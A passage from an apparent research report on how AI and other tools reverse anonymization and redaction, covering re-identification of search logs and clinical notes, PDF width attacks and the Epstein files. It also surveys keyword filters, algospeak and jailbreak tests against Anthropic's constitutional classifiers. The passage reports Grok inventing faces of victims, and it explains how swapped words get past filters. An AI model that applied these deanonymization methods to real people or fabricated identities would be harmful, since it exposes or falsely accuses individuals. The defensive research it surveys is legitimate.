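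Ko and colleagues call the unrequested matches a silent risk, but their study design makes such matches hard to avoid. They kept only tasks that needed both tables, and an analyst given such a task would naturally look for people who appear in both. Still, GPT-5's low rates show that a model can usually do the work without singling anyone out. Even if the model acted reasonably, an analyst who sees a match in its output learns something that the anonymous table was supposed to hide.

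An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's identification rate on the ordinary questions from 77 to 7 percent, while the share of tasks it completed fell only from 97 to 92 percent. When the user asked about a particular person, Claude's completion rate fell much further, from 99 to 45 percent, because it also refused legitimate comparisons. GPT-5's completion rate on these questions fell from 87 to 82 percent.

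Ko and colleagues also tested an agent with web access on real records. In 2006, AOL published its users' searches with numbers in place of names. The agent studied 40 of these search histories, selected because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, and named 10 people whose public details matched. Linking a name to a search history can reveal that person's illnesses, debts and family troubles. The agent identified only one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations. The researchers could confirm that match because the conversations came from their own group of at most 12 people.

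### Patient notes

Most patients have no public page that describes their illness, so an attacker who wants to identify them needs other records. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 222,949 clinical notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Software removed the identifiers listed in US health-privacy rules. They then trained BERT, a small model from 2018, to infer six facts from the remaining text: the year and month of the note, the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area. They searched a database for patients who matched those facts and picked one at random.

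The model recovered the patient's sex more than 99.7 percent of the time, but the complete attack identified the right patient at most 0.34 percent of the time, or about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients in the test. That top rate is about 37 times the rate for always guessing the most common values.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how well the model could infer a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 59 from the diagnosis alone, 78 from the de-identified note and 83 from the original. Removing the listed identifiers therefore hid little about where people lived. Jiang and colleagues call this a paradox, because the medical content that makes a note useful also carries information about the patient. The scores support that claim for boroughs, but a borough has hundreds of thousands of residents, so inferring it falls far short of identifying the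 patient.

The experiment does not support their largest claim, that accepting a 0.34 percent risk across the 278 million people in US cities would expose more than 800,000 of them. The six facts have only 5,760 possible combinations. If an attacker grouped the whole urban population by combination and picked at random within the right group for each person, the picks would be right about once per group, or about 5,760 times in all. The larger number makes sense only if the attacker also knows which hospital each person attended and has that hospital's patient list.

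A better-equipped attacker could do more damage, as in the earlier test on heart-failure notes at Weill Cornell. Jiang and colleagues point out that a current AI agent could supplement the facts BERT inferred with web searches, but they did not test one.

### Naming the wrong person

All of these attacks sometimes name the wrong person. ChatGPT attributed Piper's 125 words to the journalist Matthew Yglesias, and Gemini to the blogger Scott Alexander. Such a mistake is at worst embarrassing when the text is an essay about a television series, but a person wrongly named as the author of a complaint about their employer could lose their job.

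In *AgentDoxx*, between 55 and 82 percent of the names proposed by the six strongest search configurations were wrong, partly because a model could offer several names for one interview. Keeping only the names that a model rated with high confidence cut the share to between 3 and 11 percent. This filter makes the attack more dangerous to its targets and less dangerous to bystanders, but its reliability depends on the model. More than half of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "high" were wrong, compared with 3 percent of those it rated "very high". Wen and Li repeated the attack on 72 transcripts of the real Anthropic interviews for which a model had named someone, and only 42 of the names came up consistently.

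When a model had the right person in its search results but still failed to identify them, it named a specific wrong person 82 percent of the time. That person is likely to share a profession, place or employer with the real one, so the accusation will look plausible. The models that dismissed planted false details as transcription errors could also dismiss a true detail that clears a suspect. Wen and Li point out that planting false details is itself dangerous, because it may protect the speaker by leading the attacker to a stranger.

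Even at 90 percent precision, one in ten of the people an attacker names did not write or say the text attributed to them. Redaction makes it hard for these people to clear themselves. The redacted words might show that the text is about someone else, but the publisher can't release those words without exposing the person the redaction was meant to protect.

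## Blacked-out passages in official documents

The attacks described so far work on plain text, where a mask usually shows little more than its position. Governments and courts mostly publish PDFs or scanned pages, where a black bar also has a width. In most fonts, that width depends on the hidden letters, because an "m" is wider than an "i". An attacker who knows the font and its size can measure the bar and discard every word that would not fit.

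The width of a redaction alone rarely narrows the hidden text to one candidate. Bland and colleagues point out that "martian", "templar" and "mineral" have exactly the same width in Times New Roman. The surnames Hobson, Dobson and Hudson also share a width, according to the letter widths they list. Digits nearly always have the same width, so a bar over a phone number shows only how many digits it has. In typewriter-style fonts such as Courier, every letter has the same width, so a bar shows only the number of letters.

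The surrounding grammar narrows the list further, since a bar after "an" must hide a word that begins with a vowel sound. A name redacted in several places is also easier to recover, because one sentence may show that the person is a woman and another that she works in Leeds.

### One word in an intelligence briefing

In April 2004, for the inquiry into the September 11 attacks, the White House released a memo written for President George W. Bush. One sentence said that a member of Egyptian Islamic Jihad had told "an ████████ service" about a planned attack. David Naccache, a cryptographer at the card manufacturer Gemplus, asked Claire Whelan, a graduate student at Dublin City University, to identify the blacked-out word, and she did so in under a week.

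*US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo* (2004), a *Nature* report reproduced by Financial Cryptography, describes the steps used to recover a blacked-out word. Software identified the font as Arial, and a dictionary search found 1,530 words that fitted the gap to within three pixels. A grammar program cut these to 346, which MultiLingual's *True to type* attributes to the word "an". A person then read the 346 and kept seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial.

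Naccache considered "Egyptian" the most likely, and Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, reported that the researchers had high confidence in it. The case for it is even stronger than the list suggests. "Ugandan" and "Ukrainian" begin with a "y" sound and take "a" rather than "an", so the grammar program should have rejected them. Of the other five words, only "Egyptian" and perhaps "unofficial" make sense before "service".

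After the width check, grammar supplied about 2 bits of information and a human reader's judgment of plausibility supplied nearly 6. A language model can now make that judgment. But a word that fits well may still be wrong, because the bar could hide two short words or a word missing from the dictionary.

The same method pointed to South Korea as the country hidden in a US defence memo about helicopters for Iraq. Naccache accepted that it would work poorly on more than two or three hidden words in a row, because the possible combinations multiply, and that it could not recover whole paragraphs. One intelligence expert worried that rumours about which words probably fit might do as much damage as releasing the full text.

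### A deposition and its index

In October 2020 a US court released a deposition that Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of Jeffrey Epstein, had given in 2016. The court had blacked out many names in both the text and the alphabetical index at the back, but the index still showed the position and page numbers of each blacked-out entry.

Reporters at *Slate* worked out several names from the alphabetical index. Above the Law (2020) gives the example of one hidden word between "airport" and "alcohol" and another between "depth" and "describe", both listed on pages 211, 299, 368 and 407. The first name and surname of Alan Dershowitz, a well-known lawyer, fit those positions. The reporters also identified Prince Andrew, with help from a law firm's address on N. Andrews Avenue that the court had left visible.

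The index's alphabetical order limits the first letters of a redacted word, whereas a bar's width limits its length. Very few names fit between "depth" and "describe." The shared page numbers provide a separate check. The index shows only that a name came up on a page, so a reader still needs the visible testimony to learn why.

In *Reverse-Engineering the Redactions in the Ghislaine Maxwell Deposition*, Schneier (2020) at first thought the technique was new, then added that scholars had used a similar one on the Dead Sea Scrolls in 1991. Lowering the Bar's *Another Lesson About Redaction* concludes that anyone who redacts a deposition may also have to redact much of its index, including the page numbers.

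### Letter positions in PDF files

A PDF can reveal more about a redacted name than the width of the black bar does. When Microsoft Word saves a document as a PDF, it shifts some letters slightly sideways to correct differences between its own layout and the font's. Word adds up these differences from left to right, so the shifts after a name depend partly on the letters in the name. Many redaction tools delete the name but leave the later letters where they were. An attacker can then lay out the line with each candidate name and discard those whose shifts don't match the document's. Bland and colleagues wrote a program that tested about 80,000 candidates a second on a laptop.

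Of the 11 tools examined, two left the whole text under the box. The other nine removed the text but leaked at least its approximate width.

In simulations, Bland and colleagues hid surnames in newspaper text and always guessed the most common surname that fitted. In Times New Roman, the guess was right 28 percent of the time from the width alone and 59 percent with the shifts from older versions of Word. In Calibri, whose letter widths vary more, it was right 81 percent of the time with the shifts. The method works better for common surnames, because it always misses a rare surname that produces the same layout as a common one.

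Redactions in real documents were much harder to recover. Bland and colleagues found 778 vulnerable redactions in three collections of US government records: releases under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), reports by inspectors general and historical national-security files. They tested 769 of these, all personal names, against a list of about 7 million possibilities. Only three were narrowed to a single candidate. More than half matched nothing, usually because the hidden text took a form that was not on the list. The FOIA redactions that did have matches had a median of 494 candidates.

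The method ruled out nearly all of the 7 million possibilities for each redaction but seldom left just one name. This is a weaker result than the claim in the paper's abstract to "effectively deredact hundreds" of real redactions, and Bland and colleagues advise treating the method as a way of excluding candidates. Only 45 percent of searches returned any names, and they estimate that about 17 percent of all searches returned a list that did not contain the hidden name. More than a third of the lists would therefore be misleading.

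Two names could be checked because the text was still under the box. The method left 24 candidates for one and 210 for the other. The correct names were the 14th and 127th most common, so guessing the most common name would have failed both times.

The attack is far more dangerous when the hidden text must come from a short list of possibilities. In the national-security files, where the hidden words were countries, nationalities and an acronym, five of nine redactions had a single match. A bar over the name of a country or member of Congress therefore protects much less than a bar over an unknown person's surname.

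Turning the page into an image removes only some of this information. In a test on ten lines of text, it reduced the leak from about 11 bits to 8. Bland and colleagues recommend overwriting the name with meaningless text before creating the PDF. If the rules forbid that, they suggest blacking out the entire line, or making all bars a standard width and removing the letter shifts.

### Predicting the type of a hidden item

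The sentence around a plain black bar often shows whether the bar covers a person, a place or a date. In *RedactBuster*, Beltrame, Conti and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict this from the surrounding words. They sorted the hidden items in the Text Anonymization Benchmark into eight types, such as people, organizations and quantities. The best model identified the correct type 98.5 percent of the time.

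RedactBuster predicts the type of word under a black bar, but not the word itself. Knowing the type lets an attacker choose the right dictionary before measuring the bar's width. Beltrame and colleagues call it the first attack on properly blacked-out text, although Naccache and Whelan attacked such text twenty years earlier. Its accuracy may be lower on other kinds of documents, because judgments from one court repeat the same phrases far more than emails or police notes do.

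Beltrame and colleagues suggest replacing some visible letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, which people can read but which confuse the model. Swapping only five characters cut its accuracy to 19.5 percent. The defence is fragile because an attacker could convert the lookalikes back or run text-recognition software on an image of the page.

### Combining width and context

Width and context are separate kinds of evidence, and together they can identify a name that neither would identify alone. Suppose an invented memo reads "Inspector ██████ signed the permit", and the attacker has a list of 10,000 surnames. Only 40 fit the width. A language model assigns a probability to every surname from the text, and the attacker sets the names that don't fit to zero and rescales the rest:

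P(name | text and width) = P(name | text) ÷ the sum of P(n | text) over every name n that fits

| Surname | From the text alone (%) | After the width check (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson | 0.4 | 40 |
| Hobson | 0.1 | 10 |
| Dobson | 0.1 | 10 |
| Dodson | 0.1 | 10 |
| 36 other names that fit | 0.3 | 30 |
| 9,960 names that do not fit | 99.0 | 0 |

Hudson is now four times as likely as any other named candidate, but it is still probably wrong. The model ranks Hudson first only because it is a common surname, and would give it the same probability if the inspector were called Dodson.

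If a later page mentions the inspector's jokes about sharing a name with a river in New York, the model might raise Hudson's probability to 50 percent from the text alone. The other 39 names that fit the width would then share about 0.3 percent, so the width check would raise Hudson's probability to more than 99 percent.

Even that figure holds only if the right name is on the list, the bar covers only the surname, and the model's probabilities are roughly right. The result is still a guess until the attacker confirms it with a separate record, such as a staff list that names the inspector. An article that the model may have read in training is weaker confirmation, because the guess may have come from it.

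### Few tests on real government redactions

Researchers have published almost no measured tests of language models on real government redactions. Bland and colleagues tried predicting hidden words with the language models available in 2022 and found the results imprecise. In a comment on a post by Schneier (2024), Bland wrote that using the model was like searching the web for names and relevant facts, but easier. In a number of cases this was enough to find the true answer and check the width method against it. Bland did not give a success rate, and warned that the researcher's prompt can steer the model towards the answer they already expect.

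The closest large test is the one on Swiss court rulings. Small models identified one person, but the test did not use the layout of the page.

Such tests are rare partly because only the agency knows the answers. Researchers could use records that an agency first released with redactions and later released in full. The full versions would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might remember them. Until someone runs such a test, nobody can say how often a current model with web search would restore a name in a FOIA release. A few striking successes online would not be enough to estimate that rate.

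### The Epstein files

The Epstein Files Transparency Act became law on November 19, 2025. A month later, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced the release of hundreds of thousands of pages in a letter to Congress, and it released millions more in January 2026. The law requires the department to hide information that could identify victims. Readers soon reported recovering hidden material, by which they meant two very different things.

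Some of the blacked-out text was still in the Epstein files, including passages that readers recovered by copying and pasting in December 2025. The Washington Times quotes one, from a lawsuit against the executors of Epstein's estate, alleging large payments to "participant-witnesses", including their legal costs. An Associated Press story in The Standard, *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*, also describes names and email addresses crossed out so lightly that they were still legible.

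AI software can recover blacked-out text without guessing. *Reducto's Alhait and Agarwal* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports on a company whose software converted over 3 million pages for JMail, a website that presents Epstein's emails as an inbox. The software also read hidden data in the PDFs and in some files revealed the names behind the boxes, which JMail's developers then had to redact again. So when an AI tool correctly produces a hidden name, the first thing to check is whether the name is still in the file.

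Other "recovered" material was invented. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to reveal the faces of alleged victims in redacted photographs. One such post had over 17.6 million views, according to DW, which found that the models made up faces, creating false leads. A solid black box contains no trace of the face beneath it, so the model can only draw one that suits the rest of the picture. The result may resemble a real person by chance. Blurring can leave some information about the face, but DW found that these requests did not reveal anyone's identity.

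Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, examined 31 requests of this kind. Its research director told CTV News Channel that people were using Grok to create the fake images (CP24, 2026). After Bellingcat contacted X, Grok did not respond to 14 of 16 requests and answered others with completely different pictures, according to Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries*. CP24 reports that people also tried to use AI on blacked-out documents, but the best-documented inventions are faces. An invented name would be harder to spot because it looks the same as a correct one.

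### AI tools that propose redactions

The US government is also starting to use AI to decide what to black out. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who represents journalists in FOIA cases, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the 2025 fiscal year, a million more than a decade earlier, and that the backlog is the largest ever.

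*Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* (Yildirim, 2026) summarizes a *Washington Post* investigation into federal agencies' plans to use AI for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. Customs and Border Protection is acquiring a Google tool, the Interior Department uses Microsoft's, the Justice Department uses Veritone's, and the Department of Health and Human Services is developing its own. Employees still review the software's recommendations.

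According to 24matins' *L’IA va aider l’État américain à noircir ses documents* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security planned to use AI to help black out documents for more than 10 percent of its requests, or about 100,000 to 140,000 records, by the end of September 2026.

HHS has published figures from a trial of AI redaction software, which Robles (2026) reported on November 30 in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. In one run, according to HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, the software processed 13,089 pages in about eight hours and made 148,813 redactions. In the pages that people checked, it missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers. HHS puts the error rate below 5 percent but does not define an error or give the share of redactions that were unnecessary.

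That missing figure matters because software can avoid overlooking names by blacking out too much. HHS says human analysts approve every suggestion. At five seconds each, checking 148,813 redactions would take one person about 207 hours, or five working weeks. Analysts who work much faster may accept the software's suggestions without checking them, which Yildirim discusses as automation bias.

A victim whose name is left visible in a release can complain, but someone who requested a record can't tell whether a black bar covers a secret or a harmless sentence. An account of the Epstein release carried by the National Security Archive describes both survivors' names left exposed and entire pages blacked out on flimsy grounds. David Cuillier, a FOIA expert at the University of Florida, told the *Post* that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy".

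FOIA requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they have no legal ground to withhold, if they can reasonably separate them from the rest. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) proposes making AI systems do the same. Critics quoted by FedScoop's Lindsey Wilkinson doubt that AI can make such legal judgments at all. Marshall would allow AI for simple tasks such as sorting duplicates, and wants agencies to test whether each use gets more information to the public sooner. The Justice Department has not issued the guidance on AI that a federal advisory subcommittee called for in 2024.

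## Substituted words and keyword filters

The government redactions that were easiest to undo were those that could hide only a few possible words, such as the name of a country. A keyword filter is even weaker, because the words it blocks are usually common and obvious from the rest of the sentence. Suppose a company forbids its cooking assistant to discuss cake. The filter blocks every request that contains the letters "cake" and passes the rest to a language model.

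| Request | Filter | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I bake a chocolate cake? | Blocks | Cake |
| How do I make a Vicky sponge? | Passes | Cake |
| What do people bake for a birthday and put candles on? | Passes | Cake |
| How long should I bake a three-layer chocolate ____ with buttercream? | Passes | Cake |
| How do I stop my pancakes sticking? | Blocks | Pancakes |
| How do I get caked-on grease off a tray? | Blocks | A clean tray |

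A keyword filter that searches for "cake" will miss "Vicky sponge", a British nickname for a sponge cake with jam, because the filter only compares strings of characters. A language model was probably trained on many recipes that use the nickname, so it connects the nickname with the cake. If the word "cake" is blanked out of a description that mentions three chocolate layers and buttercream, the model can recover it just as easily, because few other things fit that description.

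A longer list creates new mistakes. If the company adds "sponge", the filter blocks questions about washing up. If it matches only the whole word "cake", it lets through "pancakes", but also "cupcakes" and "cheesecake". In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tried a broader rule that banned every token that began the same way as a forbidden word. One forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the rule blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words.

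The weakness also affects serious subjects. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges research showing that substituting innocuous words can get requests past both filters and a model's safety training. But a model that understands a disguised request can still refuse it. Unlike a filter that only compares strings, a model that knows what a Vicky sponge is can decline to discuss it.

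### A game with banned words

The party game Taboo works like a keyword filter. One player describes a word without using it or a few related words, and the others guess. In a transcript in *Playpen* (2025), the target is "ordinary" and the player may not say "common", "normal" or "plain". The clue "Not fancy or special" is enough for the word to be guessed.

Candussio and colleagues had people play a word-guessing game in Italian. Listeners guessed the word from 95 percent of spontaneous descriptions and 85 percent of carefully written ones. Two small open models did far worse on descriptions written by people. Gemma 3 4B never ranked the right word first, and ranked it in the top ten at most 30 percent of the time. gpt-oss-20b almost never ranked it in the top ten.

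These results show that a model does not always recognize what a disguised word stands for, but they probably understate what the models could do. The researchers scored only the first token each model would produce after the description, and gpt-oss-20b is built to reason before it answers. A request to a cooking assistant is also easier to interpret than a Taboo clue, because the subject is already known to be food.

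### Wordplay under censorship

People substituted words to get past filters long before chatbots existed. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) summarizes earlier research on China, where censors tolerate criticism of individual officials but suppress posts that might lead to collective action. Activists respond with metaphors, animal symbols and words that sound like the forbidden ones. Mandarin suits this wordplay because many characters share a sound, so a writer can replace a blocked character with an allowed one without changing how the sentence sounds.

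Chinese diners use similar codes in restaurant reviews, where an open complaint might bring retaliation. One example is in the title of Wan, Li and Huang (2026), *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*. *Bu hao chi*, Chinese for "not tasty", sounds like *bao chi* when said quickly, and *bao chi* translates literally as "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can recognize the complaint, but a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense.

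Wan and colleagues collected 7,744 Chinese reviews from Google Maps, 900 of them coded, and asked five models which ones contained codes. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best overall. It found 79 percent of the coded reviews, and 77 percent of those it flagged were coded. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92 percent but raised more false alarms.

Codes are much rarer in practice than in this test. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand, they found 19 with codes. At the same error rates as in the test, DeepSeek would catch about 15 of the 19 and wrongly flag about 170 other reviews. The figure of 170 may be somewhat high, because some of the uncoded reviews in the test came from a search for text that resembled codes.

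In another test, the models predicted how many stars each reviewer had given. For GPT-5-mini, masking the coded words hardly changed the average squared error, which was 0.68 with the codes visible and 0.65 with them masked. The model evidently relied on the surrounding text. DeepSeek did use the codes, since masking them raised its error from 0.80 to 1.16. Its error was about the same with the codes visible as when the researchers replaced them with plain Chinese.

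### Algospeak

On social media, people call this kind of writing algospeak. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, define it as deliberately changing the form of a message so that people can still understand it but automated moderation is less likely to detect its meaning. Encryption usually has the opposite aim, to hide a message from people while machines can still process it. The more heavily writers disguise a message, the fewer of its intended readers understand it, which limits how much they can disguise it.

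Fillies and colleagues took 20 false statements about COVID-19 and altered up to five words in each, using seven methods that ranged from misspellings to emoji and code words. They asked seven models to restore the original words and, separately, to judge whether each statement was misinformation. GPT-4o-mini, whose results they describe in most detail, restored most misspelled and phonetically spelled words, however many the researchers had altered. When they replaced a single word with an unfamiliar code word, it restored the original only 40 percent of the time.

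Yet GPT-4o-mini often recognized the misinformation without working out the code word. It missed half of the false claims only when statements contained an average of 2.7 code words. The unaltered words still conveyed much of the meaning, as they do in a redacted document. The study used no human readers, so it can't show at what point people would stop understanding the statements. GPT-4o-mini is also now an old model.

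Sound-based codes are still difficult for newer models. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could explain 3,001 Chinese internet expressions in English. On a scale of 0 to 5, the explanations averaged 4.2 for slang but 3.3 for puns on similar sounds.

A model can also decode an expression correctly and still misjudge whether it is harmful. GPT-5.5 correctly explained one coded number as a curse wishing death on someone's whole family, and noted that people often use it to evade filters. When asked separately whether the expression was harmful, GPT-5.5 and three of the other models said no. They saw the expression without any surrounding post, so they might have done better in a real conversation. Even so, designers of safety systems cannot assume that a model will flag every harmful expression it can explain.

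### Harmless pages that a word list removed

Filters also block harmless text. The best-known example is C4, a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train models such as T5. Its makers dropped every page containing any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. The list originally served to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap et al., 2021) examined what the list had removed. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8 percent, but the paper's figures imply that those pages held 21 percent of the text. They averaged more than three times the length of the pages that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or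 politics.

The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because software estimated the dialect from each page's wording. The list includes a slur that some Black speakers use among themselves, so that word could both get a page removed and lead the software to label the page African American English.

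The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages and judged that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build such collections.

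Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found a similar problem in newer web pages. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, they ran seven filters over pages from August 2024 that mentioned people listed in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men.

Three trained classifiers each removed less than 1 percent of the mentions in every group, but they did not always treat the groups more equally. One of them, profanity-check, removed mentions of Western women about four times as often as mentions of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted removals without checking which were justified, so the classifiers may have removed less partly because they missed harmful text.

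### When a model reacts to a word

A moderation system that uses a language model instead of a word list can still react to particular words rather than to meaning. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reports that five commercial moderation services relied heavily on group names. The services wrongly flagged posts that mentioned Jews or gay people while arguing against hatred, and missed hateful posts that did not name their target.

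Safety training can create the same habit. For *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests. All the example answers explained what was wrong with the request, but only those for requests containing one chosen word, such as "kill", also included an explicit refusal. The researchers tested the models on harmless requests that contained the same words. A version trained to refuse at "kill" answered fewer harmless requests containing "kill", while its answers to the others hardly changed. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) adds that the innocent wording around a harmful request can also come to trigger refusals.

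Some words are hard for language models to judge even when they have the whole post. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Members of those communities had already judged whether each use was friendly or hostile. None of the systems reliably matched their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities.

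Four of the eight were built for moderation, but this made little difference to how they handled reclaimed words. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The comparison is slightly unfair to some moderation systems, because Chance and Chang counted any flag as a judgment that the slur was hostile, even though a system might have flagged the post for something else. The general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old.

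### Classifiers that judge meaning

A classifier trained on enough varied examples can learn a rule about a subject instead of a list of words. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from written rules about what is allowed, such as one example that permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then writes many allowed and disallowed requests and answers, and software translates and restyles them so that the classifier does not depend on particular wording. For the cooking assistant, the examples would include the Vicky sponge on one side and the greasy tray on the other.

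The 2025 system had two classifiers, one that checked the user's request and one that checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic tested it with 10,000 artificial attempts to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet break its rules. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

With the protection in place, the share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, though in a sample of 5,000 conversations an increase that small could have been chance. Running the system also took 23.7 percent more computing.

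A fixed set of attacks is easier to stop than attackers who learn from their failures. In an earlier trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

Anthropic opened the improved version to the public for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a method that Anthropic considered universal. The contest was easier for attackers in some ways, because an automatic grader gave them feedback on their progress and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

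### Reading the request and answer together

Classifiers that check requests and answers separately can miss substituted words. Suppose a user and the cooking assistant agree to call cake "the usual". A classifier that sees only the answer can miss that "Bake the usual for 30 minutes" refers to cake. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it.

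In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paid people to attack several versions of their safeguards and compared the results. They counted an attack as a serious success if a single method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious successes | Per 1,000 attempts |
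|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The individual comparisons are weak evidence because serious successes were so rare. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four, and the chance of seeing one or none by luck would be about one in nine. The three newer systems together are better evidence, with 8 serious successes compared with about 19 expected at the separate-classifier rate. Reading both sides therefore probably helped, although the systems also differed in the models they guarded and the rewards they offered attackers.

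Nobody found a universal method against the final system in more than 1,700 hours, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal methods against the version with two exchange classifiers in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Disguising text can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues measured Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions while it followed the instructions of two attacks that scattered and disguised text. Accuracy fell from 74 percent to 32 percent with one attack and 49 percent with the other. An attacker may therefore get past the classifier but receive a wrong answer, although the difference between the two attacks suggests that others might reduce accuracy less.

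The first exchange classifier took about 50 percent more computation to run than the separate ones. The final system avoids most of this extra computation by checking in two stages. A small program called a probe checks the numbers that the model already computes as it writes for patterns associated with harmful content. According to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, the probe flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges. Only these go to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because the probe does not refuse anything itself.

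In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Anthropic says it adds about 1 percent to the computing required. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses sending only doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more computing.

These results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a company can write fairly clear rules and accept some mistakes. They don't show that the same method would work for judging whether a reclaimed slur is meant in a friendly way.

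### What a keyword filter is still good for

A keyword filter works well when the exact string matters. A company can use one to keep a discontinued product's name out of its assistant's answers, or to catch a password or an account number before it is sent outside the company. Privacy tools use pattern matching for similar reasons.

A filter can keep specific words out of a model's output more reliably than an instruction. Candussio and colleagues told Gemma 3 4B to avoid the forbidden words in its descriptions for the game Taboo, and 91.2 percent of the descriptions followed the rules. When software prevented the model from producing those words, the figure rose to 98.5 percent. Nearly all the remaining failures occurred because the model used the target word, which the software had not banned.

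Word lists can also narrow down what a slower system has to check. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searches Chinese posts for strings that sound like words on a list of insults. A match only marks the word for further checking, so an innocent word that sounds like an insult need not get the post removed.

A filter also costs little to run and is predictable. Its operator can read the whole list, explain why it blocked a particular request and expect the same request to get the same result each time. The list still needs regular updates, because people invent new spellings and words change their meaning. For the cooking company, the sensible use is to count how often customers type "cake" and leave the decision about what to answer to a system that can recognize "Vicky sponge" as a cake.

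## Keeping facts from the model itself

Sometimes people want a model not to know something, or at least not to use it. Researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events don't want it to remember how those events turned out, and a developer may want a model to know nothing about biological weapons. A keyword filter leaves the model's knowledge intact and only tries to stop it from acting on a request. Researchers and developers can instead mask the text they give the model, leave documents out of its training data, or train it further to make it forget.

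### Testing forecasts on the past

Investors can backtest a model's ability to pick shares from the news by giving it old headlines and checking how the shares moved afterwards. The test is misleading if the model's training data runs past the date of the headlines, because the model may remember what happened next. Economists call this problem look-ahead bias. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o was asked for monthly US unemployment rates from 1990 to September 2023, its answers were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points.

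Telling a model to ignore memorized facts doesn't remove them or reliably stop the model from using them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010, then asked about US economic growth in 51 later quarters. When only the developer's standing instructions contained this restriction, the model refused one question, and 98 percent of its other estimates fell on the correct side of 2.5 percent growth. When the user's message repeated the restriction, the model appeared to comply more often, refusing 38 questions, but it was right on 9 of the other 13.

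Many researchers therefore hide the company's name. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried this with GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. They replaced each company's name and best-known products in news headlines with "Blahblahblah" and asked the model whether each headline was good or bad news for the share price. They then simulated an investor who bought shares after good news and bet against them after bad news. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

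| Period | Source of headlines | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to September 2021 (within training) | Web | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| January 2015 to September 2021 (within training) | Thomson Reuters | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 (after training) | Web | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 (after training) | Thomson Reuters | 6.07 | 12.23 |

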